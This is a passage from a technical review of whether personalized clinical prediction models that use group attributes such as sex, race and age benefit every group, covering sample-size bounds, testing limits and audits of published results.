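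The next table shows the full method's results. The largest gain is the improvement over the pooled classifier for the atomic group that benefited most. The last column shows how the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups changed.

| Dataset | Records | Atomic groups | Classifiers | Largest gain (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
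| Apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Arrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Violent | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

The gap in error between groups grew on two datasets and shrank on three, as expected, since the guarantees do not compare one group's error with another's. Every atomic group received its own classifier on the lung cancer and violent reoffending data, while six groups shared two classifiers on the apnea and arrest data.

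The full method had the largest gain for any single group on every dataset except the income and arrest data. On the income data, separate logistic regressions with all attributes reached 17.6 points, but with one violation. On the arrest data, the full method's largest gain was 2.2 points, while the two methods without a tree, using one attribute, reached 7.7 and 9.0, also with no violations. This may be partly because the program chooses the tree with the lowest error for the worst-served group, which need not be the tree that helps any one group most.

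The 30.8-point gain on the apnea data is hard to interpret. The six groups combine more than one attribute, so one attribute must have two values and another three. The 0-1 tree has two classifiers, so it presumably split the patients by the two-valued attribute. Separate logistic regressions with two classifiers, and so presumably the same split, had a largest gain of only 1.2 points. The 0-1 tree may have found a much better rule for one group, or its pooled classifier may have served that group unusually badly, leaving more room to improve. The published results omit the error rates behind the gains, so it is unclear which happened. Ustun and colleagues report that overall test error varied little across methods and that the larger changes were in small groups. The largest of several gains measured in small groups also tends to overstate the true gain.

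The smallest gain for any group matters more than the largest for judging the guarantees, but the published results omit it. The number of violations is only a partial substitute, because a group could have lost several points without the loss being statistically significant.

All these figures also come from a single split of each dataset into training and test data. For learning methods that are practical to run ten times, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half at random five times, each time training on each half in turn and testing on the other. Many of the integer programs took only minutes, so this seems feasible for at least the smaller datasets.

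Ustun and colleagues cite separate logistic regressions on the apnea data as a case in which decoupling improved accuracy for every group. Suriyakumar and colleagues later got a different result when they trained separate logistic regressions for six groups, defined by age and sex, on a version of the data with 1,152 people. The group that benefited most gained 21.7 points, but the worst-affected group lost 7.8.

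## Whether the guarantees can be checked, and what later tests found

The full method had no detected violations in the 2019 experiments, but a test with little data has little power to detect them. A developer could instead rely on a mathematical guarantee for the training data, or ask for proof that every group gains. Both require more people per group than most clinical datasets contain.

### How many people the theorem requires

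Ustun and colleagues prove that gains on the training data carry over to the population once every group is large enough. For a group *z*, let ε_z be the smallest gain, on the training data, of its assigned classifier over the pooled classifier and every other group's classifier. Both guarantees then hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every ε_z is positive and every group has at least this many training cases:

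n_z ≥ [64 ln |H| + 4 ln(2|Z|² / δ)] / ε_z²

Here |H| is the number of classifiers the program chooses among, and |Z| is the number of atomic groups. With six groups, 1,000 candidate classifiers, a gain of 10 points and 90% confidence, the formula gives (442 + 26) / 0.01, or about 46,800 people per group and 281,000 in total. The apnea data had 3,016 records, and only half of them were used for training. A gain of 5 points requires four times as many people.

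About 94% of the requirement comes from the number of candidates, because the risk of overfitting grows with the number of rules a program can choose from. Linear classifiers form an infinite family, so Suriyakumar and colleagues give a similar condition based on the family's flexibility instead of its size. For a linear rule with 26 features, and the same gain and confidence as before, that condition requires roughly 100,000 people to ensure rationality for a single group.

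The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It has to cover every possible population, so a group may well be better off with far fewer people than it requires, and a dataset that is too small to meet it is not evidence of harm. No amount of data can meet the condition when a group's gain is exactly zero, as group A's was in the earlier example, because the theorem applies only to positive gains.

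### How harm can pass the held-out test

Held-out data avoid most of this problem because the program fixes the classifiers before comparing them. The comparison can still miss real harm. For example, a tree might have four classifiers for six atomic groups, one of which has 500 people in the held-out data. If the assigned and pooled classifiers differ in correctness for 20 of these people, and the assigned one is wrong for 15 of the 20, it makes 10 more mistakes than the pooled one and raises the group's error rate by 2 percentage points.

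If the classifiers were equally accurate, a split at least this bad would occur with probability 0.021, which would be significant in a single test at the 10% level. But this tree needs 24 tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0042 and the tree passes. The program would discard the tree only if the assigned classifier were wrong in at least 17 of the 20 cases. Even if that classifier's true error rate on such cases were 75%, a test with 20 cases would detect the harm less than a quarter of the time.

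Twice as much data with the same proportion (30 of 40) would give a probability of 0.0011, and the program would discard the tree. Few clinical datasets are that large. In the 2019 experiments, the apnea dataset had about 750 records left for this step, or about 125 per group.

A hospital could instead use the reverse test, which requires proof that each group gains. Suppose the assigned classifier is right for 15 of the 20 and the pooled one for 5. The hospital can accept this as proof at the full 10% level, because a harmful set of classifiers passes only if the harmed group's own test wrongly shows a gain. But every group has to pass. If all six groups truly gain and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, all six pass only 26% of the time. A group with no gain will usually fail, even though a gain of zero satisfies rationality.

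### Limits on proving that every group gains

In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, including Ustun, ask how well any test could provide such proof (2022). They consider only rationality, and define the "benefit of personalization" as the smallest gain of any group over the pooled classifier. A test has to distinguish the case where at least one group does worse from the case where every group gains at least ε. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so a coin toss has an error of 50%.

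Some of their assumptions make the task easier than it is in practice. All groups are equally large, and the smallest gain never lies between zero and ε. Another makes it harder, since the result concerns the least favourable populations. For *d* groups of *m* people each, they show that even the best test has, for some populations, an error of at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

They apply this to a gain of 1 point in a dataset of 8 billion people, roughly the world's population. With 18 two-valued attributes the bound is 13%, and with 19 it rises to 97%. Nineteen attributes define 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each. If the two models disagree about nearly everyone, a group's measured gain has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Dozens of groups would then appear to lose 2 points or more even if every group actually gained 1, so a group that did lose would be hard to find among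 them.

The 97% figure cannot be right, because a coin toss has an error of only 50%. The formula appears to be missing a factor of one half, and including it would make the two bounds about 6% and 49%. The conclusion still holds, because an error of 49% is practically the same as a coin toss. For a more ordinary dataset of 50,000 records, Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the limit at three binary attributes.

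Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a bound that cannot exceed 50% and allows groups of different sizes. It is also stricter. With 50,000 records, three attributes and a gain of 1 point, the error is at least 42%. For *k* two-valued attributes and equal groups, keeping the bound on the error at or below *v* requires a group size of at least

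m = ln(1 + 4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²).

With two attributes, an error of 25% and a gain of 0.2 points, the minimum is ln 5 / ln 1.000004, or about 402,000 people per group. Unlike the condition in the 2019 theorem, this one is necessary in the worst case but not sufficient. Some populations cannot be tested reliably with less data, and exceeding the minimum does not ensure that a reliable test exists.

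The formula describes an extreme worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Real models usually agree about most people. If they differ on 4% of people, as in the example of 20 out of 500, the general form of the theorem lowers the minimum from 402,000 to about 16,000.

Cornelis and colleagues apply their bound to a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay longer than three days. They add age band and race as inputs and measure the change in error on 13,337 test patients.

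| Group | Test patients | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 |

For a required gain of 0.2 points, the bound on the error exceeds 40% whatever test the hospital uses. Cornelis and colleagues conclude that the hospital would probably keep the model without age and race. That is reasonable if it wants proof of a gain. Under the optimistic rule of 2019, the same lack of evidence could lead the hospital to adopt the personalized model, unless the loss among younger non-white patients was significant.

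Predicting the length of stay as a number is easier to test, because the size of an error gives more information than whether a prediction was right or wrong. In that version, all four groups appeared to gain, and the bound on the error was below 5%. But the smallest gain in squared error was 0.0021, just above the required 0.002, and the rule Cornelis and colleagues used to declare success does not allow for chance variation.

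### What audits of clinical models found

Showing that some group loses can be easier than showing that every group gains, since one clearly harmed group is enough. In a 2023 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Suriyakumar and colleagues apply the two guarantees to any model that uses group attributes and call them conditions for "fair use". They tested logistic regression, random forests and neural networks on six clinical datasets. The table shows their logistic regression results on held-out data, as gains over the pooled classifier in percentage points.

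| Dataset | Records | Attributes as inputs: overall | Attributes as inputs: worst group | Decoupled: overall | Decoupled: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −1.0 | −9.6 | +7.0 | −7.8 |
| Cardiogenic shock (eICU) | 1,341 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 5,289 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −6.8 | +2.6 | −8.4 |
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC) | 25,366 | −0.2 | −2.5 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
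| Intensive-care deaths (SAPS) | 7,797 | 0.0 | −12.2 | +0.4 | −23.3 |

Adding the attributes as inputs, the standard practice, lowered overall error on only one of the six datasets. The published table lists at least one group with a statistically significant increase in error on five datasets, although the text says four. Error rose significantly for 13 of the 28 groups. Testing 28 unaffected groups at the 10% level would produce about three false alarms, so chance probably doesn't explain most of these increases.

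Decoupling did better overall but could be worse for particular groups. On the SAPS data, where the groups combine HIV status and age, the overall error barely changed, but one group lost 23.3 points. The heart disease figures are weak evidence because the dataset is so small that one or two patients can move a group's error rate by several points.

No method of using the attributes was best in every case, and fixing a harm to one group could harm another. On the eICU data, a model with separate inputs for sex and age harmed older men. Giving each combination of sex and age its own input removed that harm but harmed older women.

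Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how unreliable an estimate for a small group can be. They added sex, race and immigration status to a model that predicts income. On held-out data, overall error fell from 19.5% to 19.3%, but error rose for six of the eight groups. One group of about 250 non-white women had a gain of 1.1 points on the training data and a loss of 1.2 points on the held-out data.

### The kidney-injury audit

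Suriyakumar and colleagues examined one model in more detail. It predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury who received continuous dialysis, and it takes sex and race as inputs.

| Group | Error with pooled classifier | Error with sex and race | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% | +3.5 |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% | +2.0 |
| Other women | 27.0% | 20.4% | +6.6 |
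| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% | −2.7 |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% | +8.1 |
| Other men | 23.4% | 25.3% | −1.9 |

Overall error fell by 1.4 points, but it rose for Black men and for men in the "other" category. Suriyakumar and colleagues report both increases as statistically significant. That is doubtful if they held back a fifth of the data for testing, as in their other experiments. The test set would then have had about 410 patients, and each increase would amount to one or two patients in a group of average size. For significance at the 10% level, an exact McNemar test requires a difference of at least four patients.

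Their simplest remedy is to give the two groups the pooled classifier's predictions. This removes the groups' losses and leaves everyone else's predictions unchanged, so rationality holds on the test data. The clinic would also no longer need race to make predictions for these men, though it would still need to record race to check the model's performance. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race in a clinical model only where there is evidence of a gain.

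The remedy does not necessarily restore envy-freeness, although Ustun, Liu and Parkes say it resolves all violations. By their own figures, men in the "other" category could lower their error from 25.3% to 19.7% by reporting a different race. The pooled classifier lowers it only to 23.4%, so these men would still do better by misreporting.

The results for Black women are a real example of the weak baseline discussed earlier. Their gain of 3.5 points satisfies rationality on the test data, although the model is wrong about more than half of them. A classifier trained only on their data had a listed gain of 33.1 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also suggest giving each group whichever of the three models works best for it. A developer who uses the test data to choose would need fresh data to measure the result.

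### Letting people choose what to report

A clinic can let patients decide whether to provide the information, instead of deciding for each group. Joren and colleagues call models that allow this "participatory systems". Such a system must improve expected accuracy with every item a patient reports. For patients who report nothing, its predictions must be at least as accurate, on average for their group, as the pooled classifier's.

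Joren and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a version of the earlier 101-person example, in which the model with sex and age made 24 mistakes, all in one group. If that group's members opt out, they receive the pooled classifier's correct predictions, and the total number of mistakes falls to zero. Guessing their missing attributes would not protect them, because even perfect guesses would bring back the 24 wrong predictions.

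The simplest system offers a choice between reporting everything and reporting nothing. A more flexible one asks for one attribute at a time and shows the expected gain before each answer. To build it, a program trains several models, including the pooled classifier and separate ones for each group. It assigns a model to each possible set of answers, then uses validation data to remove questions that bring no gain. A patient who has reported their sex might therefore never be asked their age.

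However, the displayed gains are estimates, and they are also hard to test for small groups. In the income example, a system that relied on training data would have shown non-white women a gain of 1.1 points but given them less accurate predictions on the held-out data. Validation data reduce this risk but do not remove it when a group has only a few dozen members. Because patients rely on these estimates when they choose, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend showing how well the test sample represents the patient's group alongside any reported gain.
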